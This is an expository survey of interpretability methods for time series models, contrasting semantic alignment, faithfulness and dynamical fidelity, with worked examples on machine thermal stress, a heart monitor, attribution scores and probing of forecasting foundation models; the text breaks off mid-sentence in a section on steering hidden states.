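# Interpretability methods for time series models and how well they align with underlying dynamics

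## Time series models and the three things an explanation can match

Interpretability methods for time series models help people understand how a model turns past measurements into a forecast or a diagnosis. A time series is a sequence of observations in order of time, usually at regular intervals, such as the hourly temperature of a turbine, the daily price of a share, or the brightness of a star over many nights. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026) describes the usual tasks of forecasting, which predicts future values of a series from its past values, and classification, which assigns a whole series to a category. For example, an astronomer might classify a variable star by its brightness curve. Successive observations depend on one another, so their order carries information that shuffling would destroy.

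Deep neural networks do both tasks well, but nobody can learn much by looking at their weights. Some interpretability methods score the inputs, some examine the network's internal values, and some replace the network with equations. An engineer monitoring a machine may want to know what the network computed, whether it uses concepts she would recognise, or whether it represents the machine correctly. An explanation can answer one of these questions well without answering the others.

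### The system behind the series

Most time series come from a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. Examples include weather, the brain, epidemics and the economy (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026, *Why a Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling*). The rule can be a step-by-step map, qₜ₊₁ = F(qₜ), or a differential equation, dq/dt = f(q). The state q is the full set of numbers that, together with the rule, determines what happens next. The path the state follows is its trajectory.

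Instruments rarely record a system's whole state, qₜ. They record some function of it, xₜ = g(qₜ). For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and velocity, but a photograph shows only the angle. Two pendulums at the same angle look identical in a photograph even if one is swinging left and the other right. A second photograph taken a moment later shows which way each is moving. Delay embedding generalises this idea by stacking several past observations to stand in for the unobserved variables. Theorems give conditions under which the stacked observations trace a path equivalent to that of the true state.

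Classical statistical models represent the unobserved state explicitly. In the linear state-space model that Pagliaro and Anzalone present, the state follows qₜ = A qₜ₋₁ + noise and the observations follow xₜ = C qₜ + noise. An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the state from the data. If an engineer has set up the equations, she knows from the start what q represents, such as the position and velocity of a spacecraft. A deep network also has an internal state, but training adjusts its values to lower the prediction error and doesn't assign them a meaning.

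### Encoder, propagation, decoder

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, fit most deep time series models into one template:

- Encoder: uₜ = Enc(x₁, …, xₜ)
- Propagation: zₜ₊₁ = Prop(z₁, …, zₜ, uₜ)
- Decoder: ŷ = Dec(zₜ₊₁)

The encoder condenses the observations so far into a list of numbers, uₜ. The propagation step combines uₜ with earlier hidden states to produce the next one, zₜ₊₁. The decoder turns the result into the output ŷ, which is a sequence of future values in forecasting and a category in classification.

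A recurrent neural network closely fits this structure. It takes in one observation at a time, and its propagation step combines that observation with the previous hidden state into a vector of the same size. In a transformer, De Felice and colleagues assign the initial embedding of each observation and the code for its position in the sequence to the encoder. The attention layers, which combine information across positions using learned weights, are the propagation step, and a separate output layer is the decoder.

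Recurrent networks and transformers store the past differently. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a recurrent network compresses history into a state of fixed size and may discard information that matters later. PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a series into short segments, keeps each past segment as an entry it can go back to. This difference affects where to look for a meaningful quantity inside the model. A recurrent network has one vector per time step to search. In a transformer, the quantity may have no fixed place, since the network can recompute it from the stored segments whenever the output depends on it.

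The transformer also fits the template less closely than it appears to from the equations. Its layers refine the representation of the same window and do not step forward in time. Durstewitz and colleagues say that transformers are uncommon in dynamical systems reconstruction mainly because they lack a natural representation of time. Calling one of a transformer's vectors "the next state" is therefore partly a matter of convention.

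### Snapshots, forecasts and rules

In this literature, a concept is a variable that has a meaning for people. De Felice and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concepts and treat the relations between concepts separately.

An instantaneous concept is a snapshot: a property of the system up to now, whose future value is either unpredictable from the data or of no interest to the user. Write Cₜ for its value. The model's representation Uₜ aligns with it if, for every t,

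P(Uₜ = Cₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) = 1.

In words, given the readings that actually came in, the number inside the model and the value of the concept are the same.

A dynamic concept is a quantity whose future the user also wants to know, and which the history allows the model to infer. Here the condition concerns the next step:

P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = 1.

A mechanism is the rule by which some variables determine others or their own future values. Formally, it is a conditional distribution, P(V_out | V_in), such as the distribution of tomorrow's stress given today's. It aligns if it belongs to the set M of rules the user accepts. The set may contain a single physical law or every rule with some general property, for instance that more stress today never leads to less stress tomorrow.

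De Felice and colleagues would ideally require equality across all possible trajectories, but they concede that nobody can verify this in general, so they condition on the one that occurred. Evidence of alignment therefore applies only to the series at hand. If the model contains no randomness and the history fixes the concept, the probability on that series can only be 0 or 1. A stress of 14.4 where the concept has 14.5 then counts as a failure, so anyone who applies the definition has to add a tolerance. The definition for mechanisms is lenient about which rules belong to M, requiring only that the user finds them acceptable. Two engineers with different sets can therefore disagree about the same model and both be right by the definition.

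The condition on dynamic concepts has no counterpart for still images. A network that identifies a bird from a photograph might first compute "black wings", but it needs the concept only once and has the photograph to check it against. A forecaster produces zₜ₊₁ before the reading for t+1 exists, then uses that output as input for the next step. The number has to keep the same meaning after many such steps, and correct readings of the present do not guarantee this. De Felice and colleagues warn that without the condition, alignment could decay exponentially over time. They report no experiment on this, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen.

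### Four hours at a machine

Their running example is an engineer who monitors industrial equipment through its temperature. She thinks in terms of overheating, which is an instantaneous concept, and of thermal stress, the accumulated exposure to heat, which is a dynamic one. Suppose the threshold is 90 degrees, and suppose that stress follows the rule

sₜ₊₁ = 0.9 sₜ + max(0, xₜ − 90),

so that a tenth of the old stress fades each hour and any excess over 90 adds to it. The machine starts with no stress.

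| Hour t | Temperature xₜ | Overheating | Excess over 90 | Stress carried into the next hour, sₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 13.05 |

By the fourth hour the machine has cooled, but it still carries nearly all the stress of its peak. The rule uses only readings up to hour t, so the history determines sₜ₊₁ and the definition applies exactly, but only one step ahead. The stress after hour 5 depends on a temperature that has not been measured yet, so an exact match two steps ahead is impossible unless the user accepts something like an expected value.

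A model's hidden state might hold only the latest excess: 0, 5, 10, 0. This state identifies overheating without error, because it is positive exactly when the temperature is above 90. But it is useless for measuring stress. After hour 4 it is 0, but the correct value is 13.05, so an engineer who trusted it might immediately return a strained machine to full load.

Another model adds up the last three excesses with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Its values are 0, 5, 14.5 and 13.05, which match the dynamic concept exactly on this trajectory. If the machine stays at 85 degrees for two more hours, the true stress falls to 11.7 and then to 10.6, while the model's value falls to 8.1 and then to 0 as the hot hours drop out of its window. The model's mechanism is wrong because it computes each value from three readings and doesn't use the previous stress, but the first four hours of data were not enough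 to show this.

A model can also have an admissible rule but produce the wrong values. Suppose the engineer admits any rule under which stress fades by a constant fraction each cool hour. A model that multiplies stress by 0.8 instead of the true 0.9 then has an admissible mechanism. If it starts from the correct value of 14.5 and the machine stays cool for ten hours, the true stress falls to about 5.1 and the model's falls to about 1.6. The ratio of the model's stress to the true stress shrinks by the same factor every hour, so this is a small example of alignment decaying exponentially.

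The admissible set must also be defined carefully. For this example, De Felice and colleagues suggest a monotonically non-decreasing stress update, which a designer can build with non-negative weights, to reflect that thermal damage is irreversible. Irreversibility requires that the next value never be smaller than the present one, and non-negative weights do not guarantee this. The rule in the table is monotone, because a higher stress now gives a higher stress an hour later, but stress still drops from 14.5 to 13.05 under it.

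Larger models can also have interpretable concepts without interpretable mechanisms, or the reverse. A dense network may link temperature, stress and wear in a way that lets the engineer inspect each value but not see how one influenced another. A linear system may obey all her constraints but operate on numbers she cannot match to any concept. De Felice and colleagues aim to solve both problems by training models on labelled concepts and restricting the rules between them. Even when a quantity can be read from the hidden state, it may have little effect on the forecast. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) could recover a trend or a frequency from the hidden states of some pretrained forecasters, but the forecasts did not respond correctly when that trend or frequency changed.

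### Explanation, model, expert, machine

The comparison so far has been between a model and an expert's ideas. Agreement between the two is called semantic alignment, and it is easy to confuse with two other kinds of agreement.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and is persuaded by an explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness also differs from being right about the subject. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by Camburu under which correct reasons for an answer are not a faithful explanation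 if the model reached the answer another way.

Suppose the model with the three-hour window predicts a failure, and a text generator adds that "heat stress has been building up since yesterday". This may be true of the machine, but the model didn't use yesterday's readings to make its prediction. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can observe a network's decision process directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

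Work on importance scores, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, has sometimes confused explaining a model with explaining the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a dispute over how to compute Shapley values, a popular kind of importance score, when inputs are correlated. It concludes that neither method is right in general, because one is true to the model and the other to the data, so the choice depends on the user's purpose. Its two worked cases, credit scoring and biological discovery, call for different methods.

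Dynamical fidelity is agreement between the model and the system that produced the data. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from low forecast error and from physical consistency, which means obeying known laws. Researchers can test only some of the laws, and many different dynamics may satisfy the ones they test. For example, a simulated frictionless pendulum that swings up to its highest point and stays there would pass a check on energy alone, because its energy remains constant.

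Their own test covers three neural weather models. Experts chose a set of physical quantities in the stratosphere, such as wave activity and wind. The researchers searched ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for combinations of these quantities that predict changes in the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the circulation around the Arctic. They kept 672 relationships and checked whether each model's forecasts preserved them. Over forecast days 6 to 10, FengWu had the lowest temperature error, at 1.76 against 2.17 for Pangu-Weather and 2.29 for GraphCast. But Pangu-Weather reproduced the average course of the index best, with an error of 0.09 against 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast.

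The result shows that the two measures can rank the same models differently. It does not show that Pangu-Weather has learned the physics, because the relationships are predictive, not causal. Some of them also involve a longer history than the models receive, so a model can miss a relationship because it lacks the necessary input.

Fidelity does not require semantic alignment. A network could store the sum and difference of temperature and stress, instead of the two values themselves, and update both correctly. Its forecasts would be exact, but the engineer doesn't reason with either number. Durstewitz and colleagues would accept this network as a full reconstruction of the system, since their criterion allows any continuous and reversible relabelling of the states. The network could also count as aligned under the definition from De Felice and colleagues, which permits a translation function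 between representation and concept, because half the stored sum minus half the stored difference is the stress. They set no limit on how complicated the translation may be, so even a bare copy of the temperature readings could qualify if a sufficiently elaborate function computed the stress from it.

The reverse case, where the expert is wrong, is more troubling. Suppose that cracks in this machine come from swings in temperature and hardly at all from heat. Holding it at a steady 100 degrees makes the engineer's stress value climb towards 100 but does the metal little damage. If the temperature instead swings between 60 and 89 degrees every hour, her stress value stays at 0 until the machine breaks. A model could compute stress exactly as she defines it, using a rule she accepts, and an explanation could report that computation correctly. Faithfulness and semantic alignment would both be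 perfect, and only a comparison with actual failures would reveal the mistake.

The two methods differ in who decides which relations are acceptable. De Felice and colleagues let the user decide, through the set M. Lassen and colleagues have experts choose only the vocabulary and let the data determine which relations hold within it. The second procedure would probably do better on the cracking machine, but only if someone had included temperature swings among the candidates. Even here, the aligned model has an advantage, because the engineer can see the stress reading of 0 next to a broken machine and begin to doubt her concept. A list of unnamed hidden values would give her no such hint.

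### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

Different kinds of ignorance about a model underlie these comparisons. Structural opacity means not knowing how the model computes its output, while semantic opacity means not knowing what its variables mean. De Felice and colleagues stress that a model can have either without the other. The system zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ with three variables has only nine coefficients, so the engineer could work out every step by hand without knowing what the variables measure. Conversely, a very large network might output a number that tracks thermal stress without error, so she would know exactly what the number means but be unable to follow the calculation.

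Semantic opacity also depends on the user. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), an earlier paper on models that predict through concepts, defines a model as semantically opaque to a given user if its decisions are based on features that have no meaning for that user.

Facchini and Termine drew this distinction earlier in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, where they use "access opacity" for what De Felice and colleagues call structural opacity. Their taxonomy also includes link opacity, which a model has when it conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws of the phenomenon being modeled. They imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. She may find a decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, even though she can read every branch, because neither shows her how the mutations lead to the disease. In their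 account, the three forms of opacity are logically independent, but one can cause another. For example, a scientist who cannot tell what a variable means will struggle to say what it corresponds to in the world.

De Felice and colleagues adopt the structural and semantic forms of opacity but not link opacity, so a model of a mistaken theory can fully satisfy their definitions. Philosophers of science still disagree about how much link opacity matters. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) responds to Emily Sullivan's view that a machine learning model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the phenomenon could come about, until scientists have reduced the uncertainty about how the model relates to its target.

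## Explaining a prediction by its inputs: importance scores, surrogate models and counterfactuals

Post-hoc methods leave a trained model unchanged and vary its inputs, or differentiate its output, to find which readings affected a prediction. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, gives a practical reason to use them. A retailer who wants a forecaster with built-in explanations has to retrain, revalidate and redeploy a different model, which is a lot of work to learn why the current one produced yesterday's number. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, had to support fraud detectors for many clients, and sometimes they could only send a model inputs and receive its scores. A method that needs only this access works on any architecture.

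The results can also expose faults in the model or its data. Bento and colleagues explained a recurrent network that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. Two features scored exactly zero in every sequence, and their values never varied in the raw data. The client's age scored high, and a later audit found a higher rate of false alarms for older clients. De Felice and colleagues, who argue against relying on post-hoc methods, agree that these methods can help find spurious correlations and biases in the data.

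### An early heartbeat

The methods are easiest to compare on a model whose rule is simple. Suppose a heart monitor records the time between beats. A patient whose usual interval is 800 milliseconds produces

800, 800, 500, 1000.

The third interval is short because a beat came 300 milliseconds early. The fourth is 200 milliseconds too long because the heart then paused. The monitor's score is the smaller of these two deviations:

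f(x) = min( max(0, 800 − x₃), max(0, x₄ − 800) ) = 200.

It raises an alarm when the score exceeds 100. An early beat or a pause on its own scores 0.

### Gradients and Shapley values

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when input i changes slightly. Here it is 1 for the pause and 0 for the early beat, because the pause would still be the smaller deviation if the beat were slightly less early.

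Gradients can miss an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

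IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores of all inputs then sum to f(x) − f(x′). If the baseline is 800 throughout, the pause is the smaller deviation at every point on the line, so it gets the full score of 200.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. The players here are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S have their real values and the others have replacement values. With D inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

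φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. This is the average change from adding input i, over all orders in which one could add the inputs. In the monitor, whichever abnormal interval comes first changes nothing and the other adds 200, so each gets 100.

Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the minimum of two variables and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. A cardiologist would probably want the explanation to mention the early beat, which favours Shapley values here. The gradient is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what would lower the score right now.

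The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input. In a time series, every reading of every variable is an input, so ten variables recorded hourly for 120 hours give 1,200 inputs. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Adaptations for time series mostly reduce the number of units being scored.

TimeSHAP replaces a whole feature across the sequence, or a whole event across its features, with training averages. It also looks for a point in the sequence before which the events have almost no combined importance, and merges those events into one player. In the fraud data this shortened the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. Without the merging, Bento and colleagues were sampling 32,000 sets out of roughly 2¹³⁹. Even with it, the standard deviation of the scores over ten runs was about as large as their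 average. Merging can also hide two old events with large and opposite effects, because together they would look unimportant.

*WindowSHAP*, by Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, gives each window, a stretch of one variable, a single Shapley score and divides it equally among the window's time steps. The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window and halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold. On 120-hour series, grouping ten neighbouring steps into each window cut processing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. When neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information, a window also combines their importance into one score instead of splitting it between them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) suggests using windows on a model that predicts government defaults, to see whether it responds to a year of gradual deterioration or to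 a shock in the last week.

How to cut the series is still an open choice, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of doing it. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, avoid fixed cuts by sliding a window w along the series. At each position there are only two players, the window and everything outside it, so four model outputs give the exact value:

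φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x with w replaced) + f(x with all but w replaced) − f(all replaced) ].

For industrial plants, *ShaTS* (2025) treats each sensor or actuator as one player over the whole window. With 44 sensors and actuators, the computing time stays nearly constant as the window grows, but the scores show only which ones mattered, not when. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) divides the input by both variable and time. It groups variables that depend on one another in the training data and cuts each group's history where its distribution shifts. A player might then be heart rate and blood pressure together during four particular minutes. This suits cases where the evidence is a joint change that other methods would split into many small scores.

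Kechyn reveals groups of inputs one after another in a fixed order and records how much each group changes the forecast. These changes and the forecast for a fully replaced input add up exactly to the actual forecast, but the change credited to each group depends on the order. In the heart monitor example, whichever abnormal interval was revealed second would get all 200.

### Following the prediction through time

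Many clinical models issue a new prediction after every reading, so a doctor may want to know what caused the latest change. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed a score called FIT for this. For a set of variables S at time t it is

I(S, t) = KL( p(y | X≤ₜ) ‖ p(y | X<ₜ) ) − KL( p(y | X≤ₜ) ‖ p(y | X<ₜ, x_S,ₜ) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is how far the prediction moved when all the readings at time t arrived. The second is the distance that would remain if only the variables in S had arrived. To compute the second term, FIT keeps the actual values of S and draws the other variables from a generator, a separate model trained to produce plausible current readings from past ones. A negative score means that S alone would have moved the prediction farther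 from the one made with all the readings. Because S can contain several variables, FIT can score a simultaneous change in heart rate and blood pressure.

FIT compares only consecutive predictions, so it can credit the wrong input when an effect is delayed. For example, another monitor might raise its alarm one beat after any interval shorter than 600. The prediction does not change when the short interval arrives, so that interval scores 0. The prediction changes at the next interval, which gets the credit even though it did not cause the alarm.

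Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with WinIT. They remove a variable from time a to time b, fill the gap from a generator, and call the resulting change in the prediction at time b i(a, b). The importance of the single reading at a is the difference

I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a+1, b),

which they then average over a window of later predictions. For the delayed alarm, removing both intervals cancels the alarm and removing only the later one does not, so the short interval gets full credit. The original monitor is harder. Removing the pause alone already brings its score to 0, and removing the early beat as well makes no further difference. If an effect needs two readings together, the subtraction can assign all of it to the later one.

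Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, find all the scores at once. Their method, Dynamask, gives every reading a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaces the reading x with

m·x + (1 − m)·μ,

where μ is the variable's average over nearby time steps. (A blur over time can take the place of the average.) An optimiser adjusts the mask so that the model's output stays close to the original. One penalty holds the share of readings kept to a fraction the user chooses, and another discourages scores that jump from step to step. If the user allows half the readings in the heart example, and leaves out the penalty on jumps, the best mask keeps the early beat and the pause.

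| Explanation of the monitor's score of 200 | Early beat | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 |
| FIT | 0 | the whole shift |
| WinIT | 0 | 200 |
| Dynamask, keeping half the readings | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. The methods define importance differently, so two score maps can disagree without either being wrong.

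### What to put in place of a reading

Nearly all these methods need a replacement value. Swapping one loan applicant's income for the average usually produces another believable applicant, but replacing a value in a time series can create an event. If the early beat's interval of 500 milliseconds is replaced with 0, the monitor registers the beat as 800 milliseconds early. The pause is still the smaller deviation, so the score stays at 200 and the early beat appears not to matter.

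Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested whether zeros stand for missing information. They trained the ROCKET classifier on 49 two-class datasets, then gave it all-zero series. On 42 of the datasets, it assigned one class a probability above 0.95. They recommend a replacement series for which a two-class model predicts a probability near 0.5. For a model that predicts a number, the user should first pick a reference value r, so that the explanation shows why the model predicted this value and not r.

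Much of a reading's meaning also depends on the readings around it. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a trading model that sells just after a price peak. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak, so an explanation method that treats them as unrelated inputs loses this context. For heartbeat classification, Neves (2021) suggests using the signal's derivative as well as its values to account for the dependence between neighbouring samples.

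Smoother replacements can also miss important inputs. Suppose a machine runs at a steady 100 degrees for the whole window and the model predicts failure because of the heat. The average of nearby readings is also 100, so Dynamask can replace every reading without changing the prediction, and the heat looks irrelevant. A generator has a similar weakness. After several hot hours, it will probably produce another hot hour, so replacing a reading that was easy to predict barely changes the model's prediction.

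*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) turns this into a precise objection. Take a series in which x₂ always equals δx₁, and compare two models:

f₁ = βx₂ and f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁).

The term in brackets is 0 for every series that can occur, so the models always agree. But KernelSHAP gave x₁ a score of 0.00 in f₁ and 0.20 in f₃, because its replacements break the link between x₁ and x₂. Integrated gradients did the same. The paper counts this as an error, but f₃ does use x₁ and would behave differently from f₁ if a faulty sensor broke the link. This is the choice Chen and colleagues described between being true to the data and being true to the model. Someone who wants to understand normal operation can reasonably call the score an error, while someone worried about sensor faults would want to see it.

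### Surrogates and learned explainers

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original, usually near one input. The best-known method, LIME, changes the input many times, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. For a series, one can cut it into segments and fit

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where zⱼ is 1 if segment j keeps its real values and 0 if it does not. LIMESegment, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe briefly, combines its own procedure for cutting the series with replacements based on the series' background frequency.

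In the heart monitor, switching the two abnormal intervals on and off gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 200. The best linear fit to these four cases is −50 + 100z₃ + 100z₄, which correctly identifies both intervals. But it predicts 150 instead of 200 for the actual heartbeat, and 50 instead of 0 for an early beat alone, because a sum cannot express the condition that both must occur.

In *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues use a neural network as the surrogate. Their system, TimeX, has one network that assigns each reading a probability of staying visible, and a second that predicts from the visible readings alone. The second starts as a copy of the original model's encoder, then trains on masked series so that it learns to handle gaps in the input. It is trained to match both the original's predictions and the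 distances between the original's hidden states, so two heartbeats that are close together in the original should also be close in the surrogate. A further penalty encourages explanations made of connected stretches rather than isolated points. On a heart trace, such a stretch might cover the QRS complex, the sharp spike produced when the main chambers contract. TimeX also learns a set of typical explanations, so a user can find heartbeats that it explains in the same way. A successor, TimeX++, trains a network to produce altered series that resemble real data and keep the original label.

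TimeX avoids feeding strange inputs to the original model, but its mask then shows which parts of the series the surrogate relies on. De Felice and colleagues criticize explanation methods in general because the model that explains a prediction is different from the one that made it. Matching the surrogate's hidden states to the original model's narrows this gap, but two networks can agree on every training example and still rely on different parts of the series.

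### Counterfactual series

A counterfactual explanation is a series x′ as close as possible to the original that gets a different label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x).

For the heart monitor, shortening the pause from 1000 to 900 milliseconds lowers the score to 100 and cancels the alarm. Moving the early beat would take a change of 200 milliseconds, so the nearest counterfactual changes the pause. It shows the user how much change would have been enough, which no score map does, and she can check it by running the model once.

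The counterfactual is less informative about the heart than about the monitor. The search can adjust the two intervals independently because they are separate inputs to the monitor, but the pause followed from the early beat. If that beat had come on time, there would probably have been no pause. One method stays closer to what can happen by copying pieces of a real series with the other label into the original until the label flips. LASTS, another system that Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe, generates one similar series with the same label and one with a different label, and adds a rule about which patterns lead to which class.

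### Attention weights

Many researchers present a transformer's attention weights as importance scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar doubt this because Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that one can change a model's attention weights considerably without affecting its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the learned weights may still explain a prediction even if other weights would produce the same one.

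Attention weights and Shapley values can also emphasise different parts of a series. In *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, the attention weights followed the seasonal pattern of the series, while about 85% of the total Shapley magnitude fell on the ten most recent steps. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a reading raised or lowered the forecast. They are easy to inspect and may suggest which inputs to examine, but conclusions drawn from them need support from an experiment on the inputs.

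### From a place in the series to a concept

A score map for a heartbeat marks time intervals, such as the third and fourth. De Felice and colleagues contrast "timestep 47" with a clinician's description of the same moment, "onset of tachycardia", the start of an abnormally fast heartbeat. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) also computes scores for frequencies and summary statistics of the series, which may be closer to an expert's vocabulary, but the designer must choose those quantities in advance.

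The map also doesn't show which rule the monitor uses. A second monitor could add a third of the early beat's deviation to half of the pause's. For this patient, it would compute 100 + 100 = 200, with the same Shapley values as the first monitor. But if a beat came 400 milliseconds early and no pause followed, the second monitor would score 133 and raise an alarm, while the first would score 0. A counterfactual gives a little more information about the rule, because it locates one point where the decision changes.

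Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that naming the concept is the expert's job, and that experts can sometimes do it well. In one of the bank sequences that Bento and colleagues examined, the current transaction contributed almost nothing to the fraud score. The events with high importance scores came earlier: a change of account settings, then a login, then a transfer. Fraud analysts immediately recognised this pattern as a typical account takeover.

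It helped that the inputs were named events. A cardiologist can do something similar with a highlighted QRS complex, but few people could do it with a highlighted stretch of vibration data. De Felice and colleagues object that the user has to work out what the highlighted inputs mean, with no guarantee that this is possible or that the model uses the pattern she has recognised. If a map highlights two hot hours before a predicted machine failure, an engineer may well think of thermal stress, but the map would also be consistent with a model that only counts hot hours. Her label, "thermal stress", also has no value that the model could carry into the next hour, so it cannot meet the condition for a dynamic concept.

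## Reading the hidden states of trained forecasters

If a trained forecaster computes a value for thermal stress, that value is somewhere in its hidden states, so it is reasonable to look there before building a new model around the concept. A time series foundation model is a large network pretrained on many series from many fields, which forecasts new series without further training. It may have had to learn general quantities such as trend, period and volatility to handle so many kinds of series with one set of weights. An engineer who found these quantities in the hidden states could use them directly, without labelling data or training a restricted model that might forecast worse.

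Much of this research concerns two such models, Chronos and MOMENT. Chronos rounds each value to one of 4,096 levels and predicts the next level, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its encoder processes the history and its decoder produces the forecast. MOMENT takes short segments of a series as input and was trained to fill in missing stretches. In both models, each layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts to a running vector at every position. This vector is the hidden state h that researchers try to read.

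### Probes, and what the raw series already contains

A probe is a simple model trained to read a known quantity from hidden states. The researcher leaves the forecaster's weights alone, generates series in which the quantity c is known, records h at some layer, and fits

ĉ = w·h + b.

If the probe is accurate on new series, the hidden state contains the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network described earlier, which stores the sum and difference of temperature and stress, would pass this test for stress.

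In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) probed every layer of Chronos and MOMENT for seven concepts. Their synthetic series included trends, sudden shifts in level or variance, sums of sine waves, and the process xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + noise, where the probe had to recover φ. Most concepts became readable by the second layer. Variance shifts became easier to read in deeper layers, while sums of sine waves and waves with a warped time axis remained the hardest. Probe errors were lower for Chronos than for MOMENT on every concept.

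A probe's success in early layers is hard to interpret, because some quantities are weighted sums of the input and can be computed without a network. For example, the slope of three equally spaced readings is (x₃ − x₁)/2. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, measured this effect in PatchTST, which first converts each segment of 16 readings into a vector by weighted sums. A probe on that vector, before any layer had processed it, could tell whether the segment rose or fell with 94.9 to 99.9% accuracy. For volatility, roughness and spectral entropy (how evenly a signal's power spreads over frequencies), which depend on squares of the readings, the probe's accuracy was only 27.7 to 54.9%, where guessing gives 25%.

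The first layer then raised the average accuracy on these three by 26.7 percentage points, with the feed-forward part contributing about 20 and attention about 6. Probes trained on random labels never exceeded 26.4%, so memorisation does not explain the gain. PatchTST therefore computes something about volatility, whereas the direction of the trend was already present in the input. By the same reasoning, Pandey and colleagues' result for φ is more interesting than their result for slope, because estimating φ requires multiplying neighbouring readings.

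The probe must also stay simple. When Kim and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the network could already extract these properties from the initial vector, so its success reflected the probe's own capacity more than PatchTST's processing. Where a property appears also depends on how the model divides the series. With one reading per position instead of 16, the feed-forward gain fell to 2.3 points and attention contributed most.

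In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) separated rising from falling series in MOMENT using the first and last segments, and straight lines from sine waves using the whole series. They found no particular place that distinguished large amplitudes from small ones, possibly because MOMENT rescales every series before processing it.

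Real series usually combine several patterns. Pandey and colleagues found that probes trained on one concept did worse on series that mixed two. Yet when they added the hidden vectors of two single-concept series, the sum had a cosine similarity near 1 with the hidden vector of the combined series. A large component common to all series could explain both results. For example, if the vectors for two concepts are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the last two entries are the concept values, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with (10, −1, −1), even though both concept values in that vector have the wrong sign. The probe test is more informative because it checks the concept values themselves.

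### Steering a forecast

Since a readable quantity may have no effect on the output, Wiliński and colleagues tested for influence by changing the hidden states. They ran many sine waves and many straight lines through a model, took the median hidden state of each group at every layer i, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction Sᵢ. Then they gave the model a flat series and, at each layer, made the change

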